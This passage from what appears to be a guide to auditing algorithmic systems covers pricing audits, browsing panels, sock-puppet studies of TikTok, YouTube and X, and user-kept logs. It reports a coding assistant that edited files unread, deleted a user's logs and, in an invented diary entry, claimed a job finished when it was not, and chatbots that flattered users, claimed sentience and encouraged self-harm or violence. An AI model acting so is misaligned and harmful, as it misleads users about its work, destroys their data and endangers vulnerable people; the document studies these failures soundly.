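In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces American consumer-protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy about personalised pricing, which it defines as using personal data to set prices according to what a company thinks an individual will pay. A truly random test wouldn't fit that definition, so the question the screenshots left open could matter a good deal in law. On 28 October the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, lists Instacart among them and notes that they have 45 days from receiving the order to reply. The inquiry isn't an accusation against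 any of the nine, but through it the FTC can demand records of how Instacart chose its groups, which volunteers could not have produced.

### Prices that change by the second

Synchronised sessions are harder to interpret when prices change for ordinary reasons. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft fares in March and April 2026. They covered 30 routes in 17 states by video call and did further tests in person in Portland, Oregon. The volunteers generally priced a route within six minutes of one another. On each of the 30 routes, at least two clusters of prices were 5% or more apart, and the median gap between the highest and lowest price groups was 42.4%.

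Uber replied in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that these were not the same trips, because demand, traffic and the supply of drivers can change within seconds. It pointed out that a screenshot's timestamp is accurate only to the minute and marks when the volunteer took the picture, not when the app requested the fare. Uber also holds a fare for a while to give the customer time to think, so two screenshots from the same minute can show fares from different moments.

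Consumer Reports' strongest evidence comes from its closest comparisons. In one, 37 volunteers in Atlanta recorded a Lyft fare at 8:26 p.m., and before discounts most of the fares were either about $12.93 or exactly $14.99. The auditors' experts take such clusters as a sign of a common starting price. That seems right, but a single price change shortly before 8:26 could also have produced two clusters, so the Atlanta result doesn't prove that Lyft charged two prices at the same instant.

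Both companies also argued that the test itself could have raised fares, because dozens of people requesting the same ride look like a burst of demand. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who has audited Uber and Lyft's pricing for the city of San Francisco, doubted that a few dozen people could have such a large effect. An auditor could test this by having five volunteers check the fare for a route, then fifty, and comparing the results.

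Uber had also complained that the gap between the highest and lowest fares is very sensitive to outliers, and this turned out to be justified. In June it re-identified volunteers from the anonymised data that Consumer Reports had given it and reported three mistakes. One volunteer had contributed five fares with the app set to Uber Reserve, a more expensive service for booking ahead. Removing them cut the median gap from 49.8% to 42.4%. Another volunteer's screenshot showed the correct place name, but Uber's data showed a different place with the same name, so even a careful check of the screenshot wouldn't have caught the error.

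When a measure depends only on the highest and lowest prices, one person's mistake can change the result for 174 people. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles would have been safer. Reporting base fares and discounts separately throughout would also have helped. Uber notes that over 80% of the original fares in the partial data it received were within 5% of the median. What people would pay could still have varied much more, since nearly half of the prices in the test came with a supposed discount. Uber and Lyft both admit using personal data to target promotions, so an audit of personal pricing would do better to start with promotions than with base fares.

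### Panels that keep recording

A panel follows the same people for weeks or months. Its members usually install a browser extension, a small program that can read the pages their browser opens. When a member visits the platform under study, the extension copies relevant content, such as adverts or recommended videos. It removes private details and sends the rest to the auditor with the time and a code for that member. The auditor can use the code to link the records to survey answers and see how the platform treats the same person from week to week.

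In 2020 The Markup, an American non-profit newsroom, launched a panel called Citizen Browser, paying more than 1,000 people to log in to Facebook through a special desktop browser that captured what the site showed them. Facebook had said before that year's presidential election that it would stop recommending political groups. In January 2021 The Markup reported that the recommendations had continued, and that people who had voted for Donald Trump were seeing them especially often. A single session could have caught some of the recommendations, but comparing voters required a large panel of people whose politics The Markup already knew.

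Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, recruited 37,380 volunteers for RegretsReporter, an extension for reporting YouTube videos that people wished they hadn't watched. In results published in 2021, YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. But the volunteers sent only 3,362 reports, and the great majority sent none, so the 71% describes only the videos that a small, motivated minority chose to report.

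Mozilla's 2022 follow-up relied much less on people's choices. The extension automatically recorded more than 500 million recommendations to 22,722 people, and Mozilla randomly assigned them to different ways of telling YouTube that they disliked a video. It then compared their later recommendations with those of a control group. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and the dislike button prevented 12%. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the buttons caused the difference. The Instacart auditors couldn't run a similar experiment because they had no way to assign prices.

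Panels are also useful for studying newer AI features. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used browsing data that 900 adults shared in March 2025 to study the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not explain all of this difference, because the two groups contained different searches, and people may click less anyway when Google can answer their question in a paragraph.

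| | One-off session | Browser-extension panel | Phone screen-capture panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main costs | Staff to lead the sessions and check screenshots by hand | Building the software, repairing it when the site changes, and often paying members | The same, plus storing and reading a huge number of images |
| Loss of data | Immediate: 56% of submissions in the Instacart audit | Gradual, as people uninstall the extension or switch browsers | Gradual, and many people won't agree to join |
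| What it misses | Changes over time | Everything inside phone apps | Anything not on the screen, and apps that block capture |

A one-off session takes less work to set up, but the work grows with each participant. The Instacart researchers had to check up to eight screenshots for each of 193 people. With an extension, most of the work comes before the first record arrives, and each extra week takes comparatively little unless the platform redesigns its pages or acts against the extension. Drop-out can also distort a panel's results over time. If the people most annoyed by a platform's recommendations leave the platform, they leave the panel too, and the recommendations may seem to be improving.

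The gap for phone apps is serious because most people use them to order rides and watch short videos. A screen-capture app can fill the gap by taking pictures of whatever is on the phone's screen. The Human Screenome Project at Stanford University has taken one every five seconds, or 720 for every hour of use. The images also include private messages and bank balances, often with other people's names in them, so joining takes a great deal of trust.

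Screenshots taken by hand work in most phone apps and record only what the volunteer means to share. The ride-hailing volunteers used them, and an auditor can create a small panel by collecting them every week from the same 40 or so people.

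## Logs and diaries that people keep for themselves

Volunteers usually start recording only after somebody suspects a problem, but some people have records from before then, such as the log files that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, saves on their disks. Each session's file contains the user's prompts, the model's replies and its tool calls (reading a file, editing one or running a command). In spring 2026, such files became evidence in a dispute over whether Claude Code had got worse.

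### What one programmer's logs showed

benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, made between 30 January and 1 April. The name is the GitHub username of the programmer whose sessions these were. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo, who published it on GitHub. Claude itself wrote the report.

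The main measure was the model's ratio of file reads to file edits. Models, like programmers, tend to break things when they change code without reading the code around it.

| Period | Reads per edit | Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | Total edits (worked out from the percentages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | About 1,200 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | About 14,400 |
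| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | About 14,900 |

This is good evidence that Claude Code behaved differently in this programmer's projects. Reads and edits are separate events in the log, so counting them takes little judgement, and the lower ratio lasted for weeks.

The size of the change is less certain because the "good" period has little data. It contains about 1,200 edits and roughly 7% of the tool calls, and the ratio varied widely within it, from 21.8 in the last days of January to 5.2 two weeks later. January's logs would have given a much better baseline, but the programmer says Claude deleted them. The programmer remembers January as normal, which is weaker evidence than a count. All 234,760 tool calls came from one person's work, so they can't be used to estimate how many other users had the same problem.

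### Had Anthropic cut the model's reasoning?

benvanik blamed a cut in the model's reasoning, the text that a model generates before it acts. From 5 March this text began to disappear from the session files, and by 12 March it had gone completely. Each block of reasoning still came with a signature, a string of characters whose length had closely tracked the length of the text (a correlation of 0.971 across 7,146 blocks that had both). Using signatures as a proxy, the report estimated that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, and was about 600 once the text had disappeared.

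Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning only changed the display. The model still reasoned, but the session files no longer stored the text, and when Claude analysed those files it may have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning. Cherny also named two changes to default settings that would have affected the length of the reasoning. On 9 February, when the Opus 4.6 model launched, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason. On 3 March Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium.

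The report's estimates support Cherny's point about the display, since the median was about 560 characters just before the text began to disappear and about 600 afterwards. But the display change can't explain the fall in February, when the text was still fully visible. Reasoning probably got shorter that month, and Cherny more or less concedes this in the reply. It's unclear whether shorter reasoning caused the hasty editing, because a new model arrived at the same time.

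On 23 April Anthropic published a post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced users' complaints to three product changes. The first was the lower effort setting. The second was a feature meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it discard reasoning at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The third was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. When Anthropic removed instructions one at a time to see their effect, one test showed that this instruction lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

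| Date | Change | Who disclosed it | Reads per edit, week before and week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | New model, which decides how long to reason | Cherny | 6.3, then 2.8 |
| 3 or 4 March | Default effort lowered to medium | Cherny and Anthropic | 3.2, then 2.2 |
| 5 to 12 March | Reasoning text disappears from the files | benvanik; Cherny explained it | 3.2, then 1.7 |
| 26 March | Bug that keeps discarding reasoning | Anthropic | 1.7, then 1.6 |
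| 16 April | Instruction to write less | Anthropic | No data; the logs end on 1 April |

According to InfoQ, the symptoms in the audit closely match the three causes in the post-mortem, but the dates match badly. The ratio fell from 6.3 to 1.6 between the first week of February and the end of the logs, and about three-quarters of that fall had happened by the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes. The launch on 9 February fits the timing much better, but the post-mortem doesn't mention it as a cause. So the post-mortem confirms that Claude Code got worse for some users, but it doesn't explain most of the decline in this programmer's logs.

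### What else could have changed the numbers

The programmer also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. In March, 26% of requests came from subagents, extra copies of the model that a session starts for jobs such as research. If a subagent read the files and the main session then edited them, the analysis could have counted those edits as made without reading. The expansion came too late to explain the fall in mid-February, but it may explain some of what followed.

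Having Claude write the analysis also created problems. The report gives 5 p.m. as the worst hour for reasoning length, although its own table has lower figures for 7 p.m. and 9 p.m. It also reports an 80-fold rise in requests to Anthropic's servers between February and March, but it counts only 1,498 requests in February, when the programmer typed 5,608 prompts. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so most of February's requests must be missing from the count.

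The report also emphasizes a script that caught the model trying to stop early with phrases such as "good stopping point". The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the programmer wrote it in response to the decline, so it presumably wasn't running before that date. None of these mistakes affects the count of reads and edits, but they are a good reason for a person to redo it.

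Holding the files also didn't protect them from the deployer. Anthropic's software stopped storing the model's reasoning partway through the period (users could restore summaries with a setting), and its model deleted the January logs. A nightly copy to a drive the assistant couldn't reach would have saved those logs. A dated note of the model, software version, settings and number of sessions would have made it easier to tell the competing explanations apart.

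Cherny's reply gave users a way to test one explanation, because they can set the effort level and turn off the flexible reasoning themselves. A programmer could take a fixed copy of a project, run the same twenty tasks under each setting in random order, and count the reads and edits. That would show whether the settings matter now, though it couldn't recreate the February system.

The logs were useful even without settling the cause, because a complaint backed by dated counts is harder to dismiss than a feeling that the tool has got worse. Anthropic admits that it began investigating complaints in early March, had trouble telling them from ordinary variation in feedback, and at first couldn't reproduce the problems in its own tests or its staff's daily use. It thanked users who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind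 Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives had earlier attributed the problems to deliberate changes that the company had announced in its changelog, and that some users felt "gaslit".

Nolan also reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was rationing computing power. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models on purpose, and files on a user's computer could not show its motives.

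### Chatbot transcripts as records of harm

Harm from a chatbot often happens in the conversation itself, so a transcript can record the harmful act directly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some participants answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o as far as the researchers could tell.

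The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. They couldn't label every message by hand, so they had one of Google's Gemini models score each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code, with the three previous messages as context. They counted a score of 7 as a match for most codes but required a 9 for those about self-harm and violence.

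To check the model, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves without seeing its answers. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The model's kappa with the majority of human raters was 0.566, and the humans' kappa with one another was 0.613. So on average the model did nearly as well as a person, on judgements where people often disagree. But its kappa was only 0.08 on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, so its count for that code is unreliable.

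The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Two researchers read every message the model had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. Their review removed false alarms but couldn't find messages the model had missed. After suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, they encouraged violence in 17% of cases (about 14) according to the paper's text, but in 33.3% (about 27) according to its chart.

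The study includes several genuine transcripts of chatbots encouraging suicidal users, and even one would prove that this can happen. Its percentages don't apply to other users, because the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. They also had no comparison group of unharmed users, who might receive plenty of flattery too. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but that may only mean that people who are already attached to a chatbot talk to it for longer.

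A comparison group would have to come from donated histories, because public collections of chats are very different. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 300 donors with WildChat, a large public collection. The donors' conversations averaged 6.0 turns, against 1.7 in WildChat. Delusions that build up over hundreds of messages would hardly appear in such a collection.

Transcripts can also be used to test models newer than the one that produced them. *DelusionEval* (2026) cut transcripts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals into 677 conversation histories and tested how newer chatbots would continue them. The newer chatbots still showed the behaviours linked to delusion. Auditors can repeat this test on each new model, though it is somewhat artificial because the new chatbot takes over a conversation that an older one had already steered.

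Written accounts are easier to collect but lose a lot of detail. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, but could date the start of the harm to a particular month in only 86. Timestamped transcripts avoid this problem. But a relative's report may describe a lost job or a hospital stay that never came up in the chat. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or medical outcomes, though journalists had corroborated some of the events in the logs.

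Even a complete transcript covers only one service. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 312 of 408 people who donated ChatGPT data (76.5%) also used another chatbot more than once a month. An auditor who wants to know whether ChatGPT set off someone's crisis should ask which other chatbots that person was using.

Donors may also remove parts of their records. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) describes a browser extension that let users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, export their chats and black out sensitive passages on their own computers. This is reasonable, but the donor should keep an unedited copy in case somebody disputes what the blacked-out passages contained.

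In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) did not collect the conversations they studied. Their 52 participants uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories to a tool that used Gemini to label each message. Participants then downloaded a file of labels and totals, which they could inspect before deciding whether to share it. However, nobody but the participants can check the labels against the original messages, and Google's service still had to process the text.

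### How well do people report their own use?

Before showing participants the results, Cheng and colleagues had also asked them how they used chatbots. The researchers sorted personal questions into eight types, such as asking the chatbot to make a decision or asking it to lay out the options. Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent type, while random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. Participants tended to underestimate how often they asked the chatbot to judge or decide for them, and to overestimate how often they asked for help thinking something through.

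Some of these mismatches may be errors by the labelling model, because its labels matched each human annotator's on less than three-quarters of a test set. Although 92% of participants accepted their results as accurate, this is weak evidence that the results were right, since many people will accept a plausible chart about themselves.

Research on phones and social media has compared self-reports with logs for much longer. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons from 44 studies and found a correlation of 0.38 between self-reported and logged use. The average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so an auditor can't correct self-reports by subtracting a standard amount.

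| Study | People | Self-reported use | Logged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* | 319 students | 146 minutes a day | 102 minutes a day |
| *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* | 495 adolescents | 1.44 hours, asked about the past year; 1.63 hours, asked just after the tracking period | 1.64 hours |
| Verbeij, Pouwels and colleagues (2022), in *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity* | 159 adolescents | 14 minutes in the past hour | 6 minutes in the past hour |

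In the study of 495 adolescents, the average answer almost exactly matched the logs when the question covered a recent period. Individual answers could still have been far off, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average.

The last study in the table tested the brief, frequent self-reports that Stravato Emes recommends, which researchers call experience sampling. Verbeij and colleagues prompted adolescents six times a day for three weeks and received 12,617 usable reports, an average of 79 per person out of a possible 126. Each report covered only the previous hour, so participants should have had little trouble remembering. Yet they reported more than twice as much social media use as their phones had logged. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.44 when comparing different people and 0.30 when comparing the same person at different times.

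The logs covered only Android phones, so they missed anything the participants did on other devices. That probably doesn't explain a gap this large, because the adolescents in the 495-person study estimated that 94% of their social media use was on phones.

Errors like these can change an audit's conclusions. When Verbeij and colleagues used self-reported time, they found that social media affected self-esteem in 45% of the adolescents, mostly for the worse, compared with 2% when they used logged time. One possible reason is that people in a low mood answer questions about both their use and their self-esteem more gloomily, which creates a link between the answers. For well-being, by contrast, they found positive effects in 50% of adolescents using logs and 15% using self-reports. An auditor investigating distress should therefore take the amount of use from a log wherever possible and ask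 the person only about the distress.

### Writing a useful diary

A diary is best for recording what a log doesn't contain, such as what the person expected, what happened away from the screen and how long a problem took to fix. Each entry should give the time, what the person asked for or did, what they expected, what happened, and where to find the attached evidence. The person should write down the expectation before seeing the result, because it is easy to believe afterwards that they saw the failure coming. They should record the outcome as events ("it changed two files") and put verdicts ("it was lazy") on a separate line.

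Here is an invented entry by someone who uses a coding assistant:

| Part of the entry | What the person writes |
|---|---|
| Time | 11 March, 10:40. Outcome added at 11:05 |
| Conditions | Model and version copied from the settings page. Effort: medium. Two other sessions running |
| Input | Asked it to rename the date function everywhere in the project. Exact wording in the attachment |
| Expectation (10:40) | It will search the project and change about six files |
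| Outcome | It changed two files and reported that the job was finished. Four files still had the old name |
| Effect | I spent 25 minutes finding and fixing the rest |
| Attachment | Copy of the session file; screenshot of the settings |

The session file could supply the input and part of the outcome, but only the diary records the 25 minutes and the expectation. The line about conditions would have helped in the Claude Code dispute, where outsiders could not tell how much of the later decline came from running more sessions.

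A diary that records only failures has the same selection bias as a collection of complaints. The simplest remedy is to also record the first task of every day, whether or not the system fails. After 60 working days, the diarist has 60 entries that weren't chosen by outcome. If 12 of them describe a failure, the failure rate for first tasks is about 20%, give or take 10 points. The other failure entries are still useful as examples, but they should stay out of that calculation.

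With several diarists, an auditor can send prompts at random times, as Verbeij and colleagues did, and ask about the last hour or the last task. Questions about what "usually" happens invite guesses, which were badly wrong in Cheng and colleagues' study. The auditor should keep the wording the same throughout, because otherwise a change in the answers may only reflect a change in the question. The auditor should also record which prompts people ignored. If contributors skip prompts on their worst days, the diary will make the system look better than it is.

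A diarist who gets something wrong should add a dated correction and leave the original entry unchanged. Emailing each week's entries to someone else makes later rewriting easier to detect, which could matter if the diary is used as evidence, as workers' own notes of their hours sometimes are.

Keeping records can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. After seeing their results, 19 of Cheng and colleagues' 52 participants said they meant to rely less on chatbots for judgements and decisions, but the study didn't track whether they did. A diarist who notices every file the assistant leaves unread may start giving it more careful instructions, and its performance will then seem to improve although the software hasn't changed. Saving the exact wording of each request lets an auditor check whether the instructions changed.

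## Using auditor-run accounts to test what people report

A person's screenshots can show that their TikTok feed filled up with politics in October, but not whether TikTok was sending politics to everybody that month or responding to a video they had lingered over in September.

An auditor can tell these explanations apart with a sock-puppet audit, because the auditor creates the accounts and decides what each one does. The audit is a controlled test of what people report, not a record kept by affected people, and on its own it can't show that anything has happened to anyone. Housing testers used the same logic in the 1970s, and Urman and colleagues describe researchers who apply it by sending employers fictional CVs that are identical except for the name.

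### Setting up the accounts

Suppose the Instacart auditors had wanted to know whether the app based prices on how often people abandon a full cart. They could have created 50 accounts that looked the same to Instacart, with the same model of phone, the same store and the same sign-up week, and split them at random into two groups. For two weeks, they would fill and abandon a cart every day on each account in one group. On the control accounts, they would open the app just as often and look at the same products, but never fill a cart. Then they would fill the same cart on all 50 accounts in the same minute and save the prices.

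The number of accounts an auditor needs depends on how much the results vary by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two group averages, each group needs about 15.7 × (*s*/*d*)² accounts, where *s* is the standard deviation of the results. If results vary by 2.5%, as North Canton's basket totals did, an auditor could detect a 2% price difference with 25 accounts per group.

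Social media feeds vary far more than grocery prices. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* ran pairs of accounts that behaved identically, and the hashtags on their videos overlapped by 10% on average. The audit also measured how far the popularity of recommended videos fell over time, since a recommender that has learned someone's tastes tends to show them more obscure videos. Popularity fell by 67% for accounts that liked videos or followed creators at random, and by 18% for their controls, which only watched every video. But it fell by 66% for another set of controls that behaved the same way. Without repeated runs, an auditor could easily have mistaken chance, or a different week's videos, for an effect of liking and following.

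### TikTok and the 2024 election

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, tested whether TikTok treated Democrats and Republicans alike. Every week for 27 weeks, they set up 21 new accounts on 21 phones. Eighteen were partisan, with three for each party in New York, Texas and Georgia. The other three, all in Georgia, were controls with no political history. On each partisan account, the team spent a day playing up to 400 videos from one party's side, then six days playing whatever TikTok recommended. They wiped every phone before the next week.

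The Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own party than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of which attacked Democrats. The researchers had three language models label the videos from their transcripts and used the majority label. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), reports that only 26% of the recommended videos had an English transcript.

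The gap appeared in three states over six months, which is good evidence that accounts with opposite histories got lopsided results, but the explanation is less clear. The accounts differed in more than party, since the Republican training videos came more often from independent creators and the Democratic ones from officeholders. The researchers matched the channels by followers and likes, and built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had followed public measures of popularity. None of the models produced as large a Republican skew. But the researchers couldn't see how long people watch each video, which *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found to be the strongest influence on recommendations. If people watch anti-Democratic videos for longer, TikTok could have produced the skew without favouring a party.

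### Separating YouTube's recommender from its users

People who watch extreme videos on YouTube may be following its recommendations or their own tastes. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the two by giving automated accounts real people's viewing histories. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the Nielsen company had tracked.

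For each of 125 people, four accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three, the *counterfactual bots*, followed simple rules: play the top video in the sidebar, play a random one from the sidebar, or play a random one from the homepage. The researchers repeated the experiment up to three times for each person, because YouTube's recommendations vary even between accounts with identical histories. They scored each video's partisanship and subtracted:

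preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following account watched

A positive result means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The result was positive for all three rules, though the gap was small for centrist viewers. For the sidebar rules, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, so 30 of them would add 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the partisanship scores.

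So following YouTube's recommendations blindly led to milder videos than these people had actually watched. This is strong evidence that the recommender didn't push passive viewers toward extremes, at least in early 2023, but weaker evidence that recommendations had no part in what people watched. If one sidebar video in 30 is extreme and a viewer always clicks on it, an account that picks at random will look moderate, even though YouTube offered that viewer every extreme video they saw. Earlier recommendations had also partly shaped the real histories.

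A further experiment tested the complaint that YouTube keeps recommending things people have lost interest in. Accounts played 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

### Do the accounts behave like people?

The main objection to sock puppets is that these scripted accounts behave so unlike people that their results show what few people would see. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) gives the example of accounts that watch only misinformation, whereas real people's histories are much more complicated. In the Nielsen panel, only about 1% of viewing histories consisted mostly of far-right news. The TikTok accounts were also unusual, since few people watch 400 videos from one party on their first day,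 and PsyPost reports that every account had a stated age between 22 and 24.

Comparisons with real users are scarce, and their results are mixed. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes a study by Vombatkere and colleagues that used both automated accounts and viewing histories donated by real people. That study's ranking of what influences TikTok's recommendations was similar to the ranking from an earlier study that used only automated accounts, which is somewhat reassuring. But the 2025 repeat, run more than three years after the earlier study, found that watch time had replaced following a creator as the strongest influence.

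In the 2025 audit, the auditors also requested TikTok's data on the accounts they ran. The viewing histories matched the auditors' logs almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared normally. The gap therefore came from using the website, and a human volunteer using the website would have had the same gap.

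Ibrahim and colleagues checked their result against a survey of 1,008 American TikTok users. In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, they write that they became more confident in the experiment because Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their own party. This should have made them only slightly more confident, because the survey covered how people's feeds had changed over the past year, while the experiment compared different accounts in the same week. The two parties' answers about a partisan shift also didn't differ significantly when respondents were asked an open question about the feed as a whole. A better check would have been to collect a week of recommendations from real users and label them in the same way.

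Defenders of sock puppets reply that controlling the inputs lets auditors make causal claims. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) argues that audits with real users can't isolate the factor under study, because so much else influences what those users see. That's too strong as a general rule, since Mozilla's YouTube study isolated one factor by randomly assigning volunteers to different buttons. But auditors can randomly assign a past only to new accounts, since volunteers already have their own.

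The reply is right about cause, but it answers only part of the objection. If two groups of accounts differ only in their viewing history, and their feeds differ by more than chance, the history caused the difference, however strange the accounts were. That doesn't show how many people have a history like that, or whether a milder one would have the same effect. Hosseinmardi and colleagues partly answered these questions by using real histories, though they had to compress several months of viewing into two or three days.

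### Detection, new accounts and location

Platforms try to remove automated accounts, and their terms of service usually forbid them. Ibrahim and colleagues could use only 323 of their 567 runs, partly because TikTok shut down some accounts and phones lost their internet connection. After 11 November TikTok stepped up its detection, and the team had to stop. In the 2025 audit, TikTok banned five accounts during the tests and 15 afterward. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the auditors stopped testing there.

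Bans can bias a result if they affect one group more than the other. Ibrahim and colleagues paired accounts of opposite parties from the same state and week, cut both records to the length of the shorter one, and dropped pairs with fewer than 150 recommendations. This equalises the amount of data but can't recover what the banned accounts would have been shown. An auditor should report how many accounts each group lost. A platform may also restrict an account without telling its owner, so an account that hasn't been banned may still be treated abnormally.

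A different problem with new accounts is that the platform has almost no data on them. That makes them useful for studying what it shows by default. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), for instance, sent accounts with no history to YouTube's French news section and recorded the recommendations. But the results may not apply to someone who has used YouTube for ten years. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their week-long runs cover only the earliest stage of a user's time on TikTok.

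Reusing accounts creates the opposite risk, that traces of one test affect the next. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, avoided this by using each account only once. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reused more than 150 accounts but cleared their histories between experiments and checked that the old topics had gone.

Location can affect a feed more than the trait an auditor wants to test. In the 2025 TikTok audit, pairs of accounts in different countries mostly had about a tenth as much hashtag overlap as pairs within the United States. The gap was much smaller on a looser measure of similarity, at about 65% across countries and 80–90% within the United States. The auditors also found that some of the proxy servers they rented to make accounts appear to be in another country weren't in the advertised country. They suspect this led to some of the bans. *Empire Amplifier*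 used computers physically in Kyrgyzstan, which is the safest solution if the auditor has someone there to run them.

### Accounts run by language models

A language model can make an account's behaviour less mechanical. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the 2024 US election. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each post and, following a written persona based on census and polling data, chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each of the 14 personas had 80 accounts. Twenty gave X a profile that matched the persona, and three other groups of 20 gave profiles that differed only in age, only in gender or only in location. An account could therefore behave like a 25-year-old while its profile gave an age of 55.

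X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed. Changing the visible age, gender or location made little difference on average. Some personas showed significant effects, but only about twice as many as chance would produce, so roughly half are probably false positives. X had to guess gender from the display name and location from the internet address, so a lack of effect could mean it guessed wrong.

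These accounts are more varied than scripted ones, but a detailed persona isn't evidence that real people with those traits behave as the account does. The instructions pushed the model to act on at least one post in every five, and the time an account spent on a post depended on how long GPT-4o took to respond. That dependence would be a serious flaw on TikTok, where watch time matters so much.

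Morosini and colleagues argue that the model's biases cancel out in comparisons between accounts with the same persona. But a shared bias can still change the size of a difference between two groups, even though it can't create one by itself. In their results, the effect of a changed profile depended on the persona, so an unrealistic persona could easily lead to the wrong answer. A direct test would be to show the same few hundred posts to real people and to the model with matching personas, then compare which posts they like.

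The extra realism may not always matter. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 sock puppets on X during the same election and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most when X showed users posts from outside their networks. The studies measured different things, but both found an advantage for the right.

### Combining accounts with real records

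A sensible rule is to use real records to show that a problem happens to people, and controlled accounts to test why. The auditor should copy the contributors' histories into the accounts as closely as possible and change one factor at a time. If the problem appears only when that factor is present, the auditor has good evidence of a cause. If the accounts can't reproduce the problem, the contributors' records are still evidence that it happened, because the accounts may lack something that matters, such as three years of grocery orders. If the accounts show an effect that appears in no one's records, the auditor has shown that the system can produce it, but not that it happens to real people.

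The auditor should then check the explanation against the records from real people. If the test accounts that abandoned their carts had seen higher prices, the Instacart auditors could have asked their 193 volunteers how often they abandon a full cart, and checked whether those who do so most often had the most expensive baskets.

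## Obtaining data from the deployer by legal right

Most of the Instacart volunteers could only guess how often they abandon a full cart, but Instacart probably has the exact number, along with a record of which price tests each shopper was in. People in the European Union, and to a lesser extent in the UK and some American states, can make an *access request*, a legal demand for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. The response comes from the deployer's own database, so it's only partly independent evidence. But it can include things that no screenshot captures, such as a risk score or a note by the employee who reviewed a case.

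### What each right yields

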